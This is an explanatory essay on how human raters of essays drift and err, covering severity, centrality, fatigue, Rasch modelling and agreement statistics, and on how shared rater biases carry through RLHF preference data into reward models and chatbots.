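# Why human raters of fluent text drift, and what that means for reward models

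## How a reader's judgement becomes an essay score or a training signal

Raters read other people's writing and score it. Universities, licensing boards and school systems depend on them to score examination essays, because no answer key can settle how good an essay is. But raters differ from one another, and the same rater can differ from one month to the next. Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations in 1890. Specialists in educational measurement have since catalogued systematic patterns in scores that come from the rater and not from the text, which they call rater effects. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, lists the best documented. Some raters score consistently low or high, and some give mostly scores near the middle of the scale. Others let a general impression of the text influence their score on every criterion, or are harsher or more lenient depending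 on the group of examinees or the type of task.

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on the same kind of judgement. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. They use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If people regularly give extra credit to long, polished or confident answers, the chatbot can learn to produce them. How far that happens depends on which rater errors carry through each step.

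### From essay to score

Before a candidate writes an essay, the testing organisation has to decide what quality the score should measure. This quality is called the construct, which *Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, defines as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. An essay can test different constructs, such as writing skill or knowledge of history.

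A rubric links the construct to numbers by giving written criteria for each score. In holistic scoring, the rater gives the whole essay one number. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* describes this method for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test that scores essays on a six-point scale. In analytic scoring, the rater gives a separate number for each of several qualities. At ACT, which runs a college admissions test, each reader gives a score from 1 to 6 for each of four qualities: Ideas and Analysis, Development and Support, Organization, and Language Use and Conventions.

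Raters can reasonably interpret the same rubric differently. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the testing company ETS, gives an illustrative five-point rubric in which a top essay "conveys meaning clearly" and the next one down "somewhat conveys meaning". Experts therefore also choose exemplars, which are sample essays whose scores they have agreed on, and raters learn the scale largely from those.

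McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes the usual training. New raters study exemplars and the reasons for their scores, practise on more essays, and then take a calibration test, in which they score a set of essays alone without seeing the experts' scores. Raters who fail are retrained and can try once more. If they fail again, they cannot score during that shift. Those who pass must calibrate again at the start of each later shift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, say that calibration helps to control rater drift, which they describe as change in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria.

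The candidate's essay then goes to a randomly chosen rater, ideally one who knows nothing about the candidate. Raters work in teams of about six to ten under a scoring leader, who rereads a sample of the essays they have scored and corrects mistakes. The live essays are mixed with unmarked "validity responses", whose scores experts have already decided. The leader can then compare a rater's scores with the experts' during normal scoring.

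Most ACT essays typed online now go first to an automated engine that ACT trained on human scores, but on the paper version two readers score each essay, and each domain score is the sum of their ratings. A 3 and a 4 make 7 on a scale from 2 to 12. If the readers differ by more than one point, a third reader scores the essay. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes a rule under which the third reader alone determines the final score. Other programmes average all the ratings, and McCaffrey and colleagues warn that discarding the outlying rating is sometimes a mistake. All these rules respond to disagreement, so if both readers give a 5 to an essay that deserves a 3, the candidate gets a 10 and no third reader sees the essay.

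### What agreement measures

Exact agreement is the share of essays to which two raters give the same score. Wood and colleagues measured it on 5,128 ACT essays, mostly from 2020 and 2021. Two human readers gave the same Ideas and Analysis score to 68.0% of the essays, were one point apart on 31.3%, and were further apart on 0.6%.

Some of that 68% is luck. About seven essays in ten received a 3 or a 4, so two people handing out scores blindly, in the same proportions as these readers, would match on roughly 29% of essays. The statistic called kappa corrects for this: (0.68 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.55. But kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 6. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

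QWK = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ ]

Here i is the first rater's score and j is the second's. Oᵢⱼ is the proportion of essays that received that pair of scores, and Eᵢⱼ is the proportion that would receive it if each rater kept the same overall distribution of scores but assigned them to essays at random. The sums run over every possible pair. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the ACT data, the average squared difference between raters' scores is about 0.34, and random assignment would produce about 2.0, so QWK is 1 − 0.34/2.0, or 0.83.

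The right score appears nowhere in that formula. An invented example shows what follows:

| Essay | Experts' consensus score | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, sound argument | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Long and polished, thin argument | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Short, weak argument | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long and polished, strong argument | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long and polished, off the question | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The two raters have exact agreement of 100% and a QWK of 1. Each matches the experts' scores on two of the five essays, with a QWK of 0.42. The two raters agree with each other because both raised their scores by the same amount for length and polish. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that an error shared by all raters produces no difference between any two raters' scores. Eckes therefore separates methods that compare raters with each other from methods that compare them with an outside criterion, such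 as benchmark scores from a panel of experts.

Validity responses are that outside criterion in daily use, but McClellan points out a weakness. Experts pick them as clear examples of each score, so borderline essays are missing. A rater who relies on polish only when the argument is hard to judge could therefore pass every check. And if the experts themselves favour polish, their consensus score has the same flaw as the raters' scores.

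Length and polish in the table are sources of construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than what the scores are meant to measure. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), the standard account, describes this as "excess reliable variance". It is reliable because a second reader responds to the same irrelevant feature, so a second reading will not expose the problem. The paper's example is handwriting, which has no bearing on an essay's content but may sway the person judging it.

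Deciding what counts as irrelevant is hard because it depends on what the score is meant to measure. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, yet a proper part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". The same applies to fluent prose. ACT explicitly rewards it under Language Use and Conventions, so it causes an error only when it also raises the score for Ideas and Analysis. Clear writing also makes a chatbot's answer more helpful, up to a point that depends on what the developer means by "helpful".

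### From a pair of answers to a training signal

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which years are leap years. Answer A explains the rule correctly in two sentences, including the exception for most century years. Answer B has five tidy paragraphs under headings and confidently states that every fourth year is a leap year, which is wrong because 1900 was not a leap year.

Both answers come from the model in training or a closely related model. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers want such "on-policy" data because different models have different writing patterns. The rater, usually called an annotator, reads both answers and marks a scale. It may have five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. Before training, developers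 usually reduce each judgement to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, which discards most of this detail. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one.

Say the annotator is in a hurry, misses the error and chooses B. The pair goes into the preference data, and the developer trains a reward model on it. This is typically a language model altered so that its output is a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

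P(B preferred to A | x) = exp(r(x, B)) / [ exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ] = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) )

P is the probability that an annotator who sees prompt x prefers B to A, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, B has a 50% chance of being preferred. If B leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

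Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), over all the pairs. If the model currently scores A one point above B and the annotator chose B, the loss for that pair is 1.31. If the model scored B one point above A, the loss would be 0.31. Training on this label therefore pushes B's score up and A's down. The label doesn't record why the annotator chose B. The chosen answer had the headings, the length, the confident tone and the false rule, and the reward model can learn which of them mattered only from other pairs, where these features don't all appear together.

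In the last stage the developer trains the chatbot itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The usual objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

π is the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. In the first term, E averages over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them, so this term is the average reward. π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The E in front of it averages over prompts. β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how strongly the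 objective penalises moving away from the reference model.

The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, the first becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the second as it was under π_ref. When β is small, modest differences in reward can therefore change the chatbot a great deal.

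At this stage, the reward model scores answers that no annotator has judged, although it was trained only to predict which of two answers an annotator would prefer. For this reason, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy" in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*.

### Noise, bias and drift

The errors that enter either process differ in how they behave when judgements accumulate. For a single score X that a rater gives at time t, a simple way to write this is

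X = Q + b + d(t) + e

where Q is the score the text deserves, b is a constant bias, d(t) is drift, meaning the rater's departure since some starting date from the standard of that date, and e is random error: a moment's inattention, or a toss-up between a 3 and a 4. Random error has no preferred direction and so it averages out. If its standard deviation is 0.6 of a point for one reading, it is 0.2 for the mean of nine independent readings. A bias of half a point that all nine readers share is still half a point in the mean.

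With random assignment and many raters, one person's severity largely offsets another's leniency. But errors shared by the whole pool survive averaging, and the usual statistics don't detect them. The 2014 *Standards* count variability across qualified raters as error (see AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, 2014), but a bias that every rater shares creates no such variability. Classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of test scores, even includes this bias in the "true score", which the textbook chapter *Reliability* explains is the expected value of the observed score, including systematic error.

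Drift can raise or lower scores. It partly cancels out when raters drift in different directions, but not when the whole pool moves together. McClellan mentions changes to training materials and shifts of emphasis in training as causes, and both affect all raters at once. Candidates who sit the test in spring then face a different standard from those who sat it in autumn. Programmes check for this by trend scoring, in which they mix essays from an earlier year into the current pile and compare the new scores with the old. Some changes in scoring are legitimate. McClellan's example is whether Pluto is a planet, where a once-correct answer became incorrect because astronomers changed the definition. Trend scoring also cannot detect a constant bias, because if raters over-rewarded length by half a point in both years, the old and new scores would match.

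### How the two settings differ

An established testing programme defines what it measures, publishes its rubric and has raters requalify every shift. Annotation for language models is usually done under contract. In the typical smaller deal that Lambert describes, worth around $500,000, a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and use the first weeks for calibration, when a larger share of the data is discarded than in later weeks. Some preference data comes from ordinary users who click on the answer they like, without any instructions.

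Some of these projects may have good quality control, but outsiders can rarely tell. The instructions are normally private, and as of 2026 Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A testing programme, by contrast, publishes agreement figures that anyone can recompute, as with the ACT essays above.

Essay raters and annotators also do different tasks. An essay rater compares a text with a remembered standard, which can be too high, too low or shifting. An annotator compares two texts side by side and needs no fixed idea of what a 4 looks like, which removes some opportunities for error. But a liking for headings and a confident tone can still tip the choice between two answers as easily as it can raise a score. Annotators also judge a wider construct. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone,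 format, length and taste among the things a reward model must compress into one number, whereas ACT gives its readers four separate scales for a single school essay.

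## Severity: how it is measured and how much it moves

A severe rater tends to give lower scores than other raters would give the same work, and a lenient rater tends to give higher ones. A rater who shows centrality overuses the middle of the scale. On a six-point scale, such a rater might give a 4 to an essay that deserves a 6, and a 3 to one that deserves a 1.

A severe rater scores every candidate too low, while a central rater scores strong candidates too low and weak candidates too high. Because a central rater's errors offset each other, their average score can look normal.

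Either error is hard to pick out from raw scores. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes a 1961 study in which Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 raters judge 300 essays, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. Severe and lenient raters could explain part of that spread, but so could chance or different ideas of what makes an essay good. Separating these causes takes a statistical model.

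### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. It extends a model for right-or-wrong test questions that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. A facet is anything that contributes to a rating, such as the text, the criterion or the rater. The manual for Linacre's software, Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, gives the equation in symbols. In words it is

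log( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that the rater gives score k − 1. Each text has a quality, and each rater has a severity. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on one criterion, such as organisation, compared with the others. The threshold is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k, for any rater. All four are measured on the same scale, in logits. An extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of score k over score k − 1 by about 2.7, and an extra logit of severity divides them by the same amount.

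Suppose an essay has a quality of 1 and the other three terms are 0. The logarithm of the odds is then 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1. When this rater gives the essay one of the two adjacent scores, they choose the higher one 73% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 0 and that share falls to 50%.

How much a logit is worth in points depends on the scale. Take a four-point scale with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2 for the scores 2, 3 and 4. Applying the equation to each step in turn gives the probability of every score, and from those the average score that each kind of rater would give:

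| Essay | Neutral rater (severity 0) | Severe rater (severity 1) | Central rater (severity 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (quality −3) | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| Middling (quality 0) | 2.50 | 2.02 | 2.50 |
| Strong (quality 3) | 3.71 | 3.40 | 3.22 |

The severe rater takes about half a point off the middling essay and less off the other two, which are nearer the ends of the scale. The central rater has thresholds of −4, 0 and 4, and so rarely gives the lowest or highest score. This rater adds half a point to the weak essay, takes half a point off the strong one and leaves the middling one unchanged. Detecting centrality requires a version of the model that gives each rater separate thresholds, because in a model where all raters share one set, they can differ only in severity.

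The model treats each rater as an independent expert with a personal standard, and it can adjust a candidate's result for which raters judged it. According to Winsteps, essay-scoring programmes seldom want this adjustment. They train raters to behave like interchangeable "scoring machines" and report the scores unadjusted if the remaining differences are small.

The equation also makes the strong assumption that the effects add up. A rater who is harsh about arguments but easy on grammar violates it, and so does one who is unusually harsh on a particular candidate. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, a report for the English exams regulator, applied the Rasch model and two other methods to AS-level geography and psychology examinations from 2009 to 2011. The Rasch analysis showed large differences in severity between markers, but the other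 two methods showed that markers contributed little to the variation in marks compared with questions and candidates. An unusually high proportion of candidates had marks that did not fit the Rasch model, probably because of interactions of the kind it assumes are absent. A wide spread of severities in a Rasch analysis therefore needs a check on how well the model fits.

### Why raters have to share texts

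Suppose one rater's scores average 3.4, another's average 2.9, and the two read entirely different essays. The second rater may be more severe or may have read weaker essays. An analyst can't determine which from the scores alone, whatever the model, because adding one logit to the second rater's severity and one logit to the quality of every essay that rater read cancels out and leaves every predicted score the same.

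If the two raters also score some of the same essays, the ambiguity disappears, because a shared essay has the same quality whoever scores it. A chain of shared essays must connect all the raters, but not every pair has to share essays directly. Park gives two designs for ten raters who score 1,080 essays, with two readings each. In the balanced design, each rater reads 216 essays and every pair of raters shares 24. In the unbalanced design, only ten pairs share essays, with 20 to 250 per pair, but those pairs form a ring, so an analyst can still compare any two raters through the raters between them. DeCarlo tested such designs in 2010 with a related model and recovered the raters' characteristics well, though with larger errors for raters who had scored few essays.

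A break in the chain linking raters prevents a comparison of their severity. Baird and colleagues could not use the Rasch model to find out whether some teams of markers in English examinations were more severe than others, because each marker belonged to only one team. Random assignment partly gets around this problem. If each rater scores a large random sample of texts, the samples should be about equally good, so a difference in average scores suggests that the raters differ in severity.

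Neither overlap nor random assignment can reveal a change that all raters share. Suppose every rater becomes half a logit more severe between autumn and spring. Each spring essay then gets the scores that an essay half a logit weaker would have got in autumn. The raters' relative severities have not changed, and software normally sets the average severity to zero in each analysis, so the results would show a stable group of raters and a weaker group of candidates.

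To detect such a change, a programme needs essays that already have a score, as in trend scoring. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, studied readers of an American exam that school students take for college credit. They used benchmark essays both to track changes and to connect readers who otherwise scored few of the same essays.

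Errors that stay constant need the same kind of check. *What is in a Score?* (White, 2025) compared raters' scores for the quality of teaching in school lessons with master scores for the same lessons. Most rater error was systematic, and some of it would not show up in an analysis of agreement.

### Does the whole pool move?

The drift term in the previous section's formula, d(t), has two parts:

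d(t) = m(t) + u(t)

Here m(t) is the movement of the whole pool of raters and u(t) is one rater's movement relative to the pool. A rater can also become less accurate or use the scale differently without changing their average score. Wolfe and colleagues therefore look separately for changes in severity, accuracy and the use of individual score categories.

Several early studies, reviewed by Baird and colleagues, found that the severity of rater pools changed over time, though not consistently in one direction. In 1990 Lunz and Stahl reported that scoring on an essay examination was severe in the third half-day session and became more lenient afterwards. On a clinical examination, scoring was severe in the second session, and on an oral examination it showed no significant change. In 2002 Pinot de Moira and colleagues followed 78 raters of English writing for several weeks and found that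 they were slightly more severe at the end than at the beginning.

One of the clearer patterns comes from Congdon and McQueen's 2000 study, in which, according to Park, 16 raters scored the writing of 8,285 elementary school pupils over seven days. Baird and colleagues report that nine raters became more severe and one became more lenient. If each of those ten had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time, which suggests that something was pushing them in the same direction.

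Larger and more recent studies mostly find that the average severity of the rater pool does not change. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no drift in either direction on an English writing test in England's national curriculum assessments. AS-level data from 2009 to 2011 also showed no sign that markers' severity changed during any of the three marking periods.

*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report for England's National Assessment Agency, compared markers' scores with "true" marks from an expert panel, using quality checks from the 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds. Most changes between checks were not statistically significant. The exceptions were in the shorter of the two writing tasks, where experienced markers began 0.4 of a mark too severe and new markers 0.9 of a mark too severe. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become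 more lenient by a quarter of a mark and the new ones by half a mark. This drift brought both groups closer to the correct standard.

The markers in that study knew which scripts were checks and that they could lose the job for poor marking, so their ordinary marking may have been less careful. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, largely avoided this problem because the scoring system mixed the check texts in with ordinary ones. In an American testing programme, 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to 15,087 short texts that experts had already scored. On the first day, raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 2. After that, the average difference changed by less than 0.001 points a day.

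With so much data, a trend of any practical size should have been visible. But Palermo measured how far a rater's score was from the correct one, regardless of direction. A pool of raters could begin 0.1 of a point too lenient and end 0.1 too severe with no change in its average distance from the correct score. The study is therefore strong evidence that raters as a group did not become less accurate, but weaker evidence that their severity did not change. It also excluded full essays, which give raters more to disagree about.

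Palermo, Bunch and Ridge did measure the direction of change, and over a longer period. They compared three yearly rounds of a multi-state testing programme, from 2016 to 2018, again using texts that experts had already scored. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises the results. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final results was less than one point, on scales that were 432 to 582 points wide.

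Drift therefore hardly mattered for the students in that programme. But the figure describes total scores, where drift is hardest to see, because greater leniency on one trait offsets greater severity on another and each hand-scored answer is only part of the total. Anyone who used the essay trait scores on their own would get the full effect of the "moderately increasing leniency". The researchers also worked for Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company with an interest in the answer.

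Raters who score classroom lessons have been much less steady. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, analysed nearly two years of ratings of 458 middle school teachers. The raters drifted a great deal in their first days of scoring and kept drifting throughout the study, and the differences between them grew. Even so, these trends accounted for only a modest part of the variation in scores. Palermo suggests that the training, qualification tests and monitoring in the essay programme probably kept the differences between raters small, so the essay studies don't show that trained raters are steady by nature.

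A pool can also shift without any rater changing, because people leave and others replace them. If a quarter of the raters leave and their replacements are 0.4 of a point more severe, the average score falls by 0.1 of a point. Lamprianou and colleagues (2020), in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, followed the raters of a national examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. The group became more stable when most raters came back the next year, and less stable in years with low retention and many newcomers, which the paper calls "cultural shocks".

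### How much individual raters move

A group of raters can keep the same average severity while some members become harsher and others more lenient. Leckie and Baird's study is the standard example. Baird and colleagues later reported that it found no directional drift but large variations within individual raters. Palermo describes the same finding and adds that novices, experienced raters and team leaders changed in similar ways. In Palermo's own data, individual raters also varied considerably from day to day, although the group average barely changed.

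Individual raters were also unstable in the long examination series that Lamprianou and colleagues studied, where a rater's severity and consistency in one year only weakly predicted the next year's. Results from AS-level examinations in England were similar. In psychology, markers' severity in one year did not correlate significantly with their severity in another, and in geography the correlation was moderate. Baird and colleagues caution that markers differed little in these examinations, and small differences rarely produce high correlations.

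Some raters move closer to their colleagues. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated the severity of a group of raters over five successive periods as they scored an essay for the Golden State Examination in California. While the raters worked, the researchers sent feedback to the "table leaders" who supervised them. The raters' severity drifted towards the group's mean. The researchers had planned to compare these raters with others whose leaders received no feedback, but the comparison failed, probably because the leaders in the two conditions influenced each other. The study therefore can't show whether the feedback caused the drift.

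Part of such a movement can come from error in the severity estimates. The raters who look most severe in the first period are partly those who happened to get essays that made them look more severe than they are. They will tend to look less extreme in the second period even if they have not changed. If the whole spread of severities narrowed, that would be better evidence that raters were converging.

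Chance can also make a steady rater look unstable, which complicates the findings of instability. Suppose a rater's standard never changes, but the rater's reactions to individual essays add an error with a standard deviation of 0.6 of a point. If each check consists of five essays, the rater's average error on a check has a standard deviation of 0.27 of a point (0.6 divided by the square root of 5), and the difference between two checks has a standard deviation of 0.38. A supervisor would see the rater's severity seem to swing by a third of a point from one check to the next, though only the selection of essays had changed.

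Palermo notes that Leckie and Baird proposed an explanation of this kind for the variation they found, and the variance figures in Palermo's own study fit it. Differences between raters in overall accuracy explained 2.9% of the variation in scoring errors, and differences between teams explained 0.7%. Differences between texts explained 22%, since some texts were harder for everyone to score. The residual, 71%, includes the reactions of particular raters to particular texts. These figures are shares of the variation in accuracy, not in severity. A rater who always scores a point too low is as inaccurate as one who always scores a point too high, so the 2.9% does not measure how far apart the raters' standards were.

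Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked more closely at individual raters, using data from 101 raters and 28 check essays in the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature examination. According to Baird and colleagues' summary, a small proportion of raters became significantly more severe or more lenient, usually on a single check rather than as part of a trend. A test that wrongly flags 5% of stable raters would flag about five of the 101 even if none had changed. A difficult essay or a bad hour could also produce a change that disappears by the next check.

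### Changes in accuracy and use of the scale

Myford and Wolfe mainly wanted to detect changes that a measure of severity would miss. They found that some raters' accuracy changed significantly during scoring, and that others began to use particular score categories differently. A rater who gave every score from 1 to 9 in the first days and mostly 4s, 5s and 6s by the end could keep the same average. In the Rasch model, that rater's thresholds would have moved while their severity stayed the same.

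Park simulated raters who scored essays on two occasions, and changed either their severity or their discrimination, meaning how well they told better essays from worse ones. A statistical model then used the scores to sort the essays into the rubric's categories. Changes in discrimination affected the model's accuracy more than changes in severity, which had only a minimal effect.

That result is reassuring about severity only for programmes that use such a model. The model estimates where each rater draws the line between one score and the next, so it can adjust for a rater who starts giving lower scores. Poor discrimination is harder to correct, because a rater who can't tell a 3 from a 4 hasn't supplied the information an adjustment needs. Most candidates, however, receive raw scores, perhaps averaged over two readers, with no correction for a rater's severity.

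*Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments* found larger effects. Severity, centrality and misfit (ratings too erratic or too regular for the model) all substantially affected estimates of students' achievement and the categories into which students fell. This conflicts less than it seems to with the studies that found small effects, because Palermo, Bunch and Ridge measured how much changes in the raters moved students' scores over the years, which was hardly at all. A rater who is equally severe every year doesn't add to that measure, but can still lower a particular student's grade.

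### When unstable raters matter although the pool holds still

If essays are assigned to raters at random, shifts in severity in different directions largely cancel out in the average score for a state or a country, but not in the score of a candidate whose essay only one or two people read. Suppose a candidate deserves a score 0.2 points above the pass mark, and raters' severities that day are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Ignoring all other errors, the candidate has a 25% chance of failing with one reader, 17% with two, and about 2% with nine. If similar numbers of candidates deserve scores just above and just below the mark, the overall pass rate barely changes, because about as many people pass undeservedly as fail undeservedly.

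How a programme assigns essays to raters also matters. If 200 essays from one school go to 200 different raters, the error in the school's average due to rater severity has a standard deviation of about 0.02 of a point. If one rater reads them all, the standard deviation is 0.3, the same as for a single essay. The school would then look better or worse than its neighbours because of who marked its essays and on which day.

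Raters' accuracy can also depend on their team. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, examined the 2003 marking of English A-levels, the exams that most university applicants take. The study covered 567 raters in 110 teams. Each team trained face to face under a supervisor, and each rater then scored five scripts for which the principal examiner had already set the correct marks. A rater's team explained 16% of the otherwise unexplained variation in accuracy, and differences between raters within a team explained 6%. The supervisors had apparently created local scoring cultures that departed from the principal examiner's standard. A second reading by someone from the same team would do little to correct such an error.

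In Palermo's study, by contrast, teams accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The two programmes had different tasks and scales, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But Palermo's raters all had the same training, with scripted videos for remote raters, which left team leaders less room to develop their own standards.

Unstable raters also make severity harder to correct for. The natural correction is to estimate each rater's severity and add that amount back to the rater's later scores. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested how long such estimates remain useful, using data from four components of an American licensing examination for doctors in which raters judge clinical skills. Park reports that the corrections improved scores within a period of one or two months, but after five or six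 months they no longer helped and sometimes made the scores worse.

A short calculation shows how an out-of-date correction can do harm. Suppose that raters' severities have the same variance, σ², at two dates, and that ρ is the correlation between a rater's severity at the first date and at the second. Without any correction, severity adds an error with variance σ² to the later scores. If the programme subtracts the old severity from the new one, the variance of what remains is

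Var(new − old) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, the correction removes 80% of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it leaves the error variance unchanged. With a correlation of 0.2, it increases the error variance by 60%, because the programme is compensating candidates for a severity that their rater no longer has. Mistakes in the original severity estimates add further error, so in practice the correlation has to be somewhat above 0.5 for the correction to help.

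By this standard, it would have been a poor choice to correct the AS-level psychology markers using the previous year's severities, which had no significant correlation with the next year's. Congdon and McQueen saw significant changes in severity within a single week, and Park reports that their findings favoured estimating severity afresh on each scoring occasion.

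## Why a rater's standard moves

Raters drift as they gain practice and get tired. They also react to the text they have just read, adjust to colleagues and supervisors, and change their minds about what matters as they see more examples. Each of these causes should leave its own pattern in the scores, though some patterns are much easier to detect than others.

*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) sorts the patterns of drift into three pairs. Primacy and recency are changes in severity, where the rater scores early texts more harshly or leniently than late ones. Differential centrality and extremism are changes in how the rater uses the scale, where scores bunch in the middle or spread towards the ends. Practice and fatigue are changes in accuracy.

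The researchers then simulated ratings, so that they knew which raters had changed, and tested whether a Rasch analysis could find them. It detected changes in severity and in how raters used the scale, particularly when these were moderate or large. It mostly missed the effects of practice and fatigue, and had a better than even chance of detecting them only when they were very large.

A change in severity moves a rater's average score, while practice and fatigue may change only how widely the rater's errors scatter, which takes more data to measure. Suppose a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 of a point, and a supervisor has check essays with known scores. The supervisor needs about 63 check essays before a 0.3-point change in severity and 63 after to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.72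 takes nearly 240 before and 240 after. A Rasch analysis that finds no fatigue is therefore weak evidence that the raters weren't tired.

### Practice and fatigue

Practice should make raters faster and less erratic, with most of the gain early on. Fatigue should make errors grow during a shift and shrink after a rest.

Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 raters on four schedules that differed in shift length and in the length of sessions between breaks. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of the TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants. Of these, 5,446 already had "true" scores. Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions.

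Accuracy was high overall, and listening to speech may tire people differently from reading essays, but the study is still better evidence of fatigue than a trend in ordinary scores could be. Palermo found that accuracy barely changed from one day to the next, which is consistent with fatigue because tired raters can recover overnight.

Practice doesn't necessarily make raters agree more. Davis (2014), who studied how people learn to score spoken English, cites research in which essay raters became more consistent with themselves as they gained experience, but not always with each other. In the terms used earlier, their random error shrank while their individual biases remained.

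Repetition can also make raters more lenient. In an experiment in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, people rated short stories in random order over two weeks, and their ratings became more positive. The proposed explanation is that judging gets easier with repetition, and that this ease makes the judgements more favourable. The paper reports the same trend among the judges of a television dance competition over 20 seasons. The dancers may have improved, but better stories can't explain the rise in the experiment because the order was random.

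Examiners in medicine have moved the other way. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* studied clinical exams in which examiners scored video recordings as well as live students. The same recordings received scores about 6% lower when examiners saw them late in the sequence, so the examiners' standard must have changed. There is evidence of drift in both directions, so we can't assume that a long stretch of rating makes people kinder or harsher.

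Fatigue is hard to identify from records of ordinary work, as a recent labelling project shows. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

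The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "autopilot" in two of the three students. But labels in random order, in the proportions of the final dataset, would produce runs averaging about 1.6. The late runs were only slightly longer, and a modest change in the mix of labels could explain them.

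Speed did not explain the decline either. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest drop came while agreement was still stable. The best predictor of agreement was whether the students worked at the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last.

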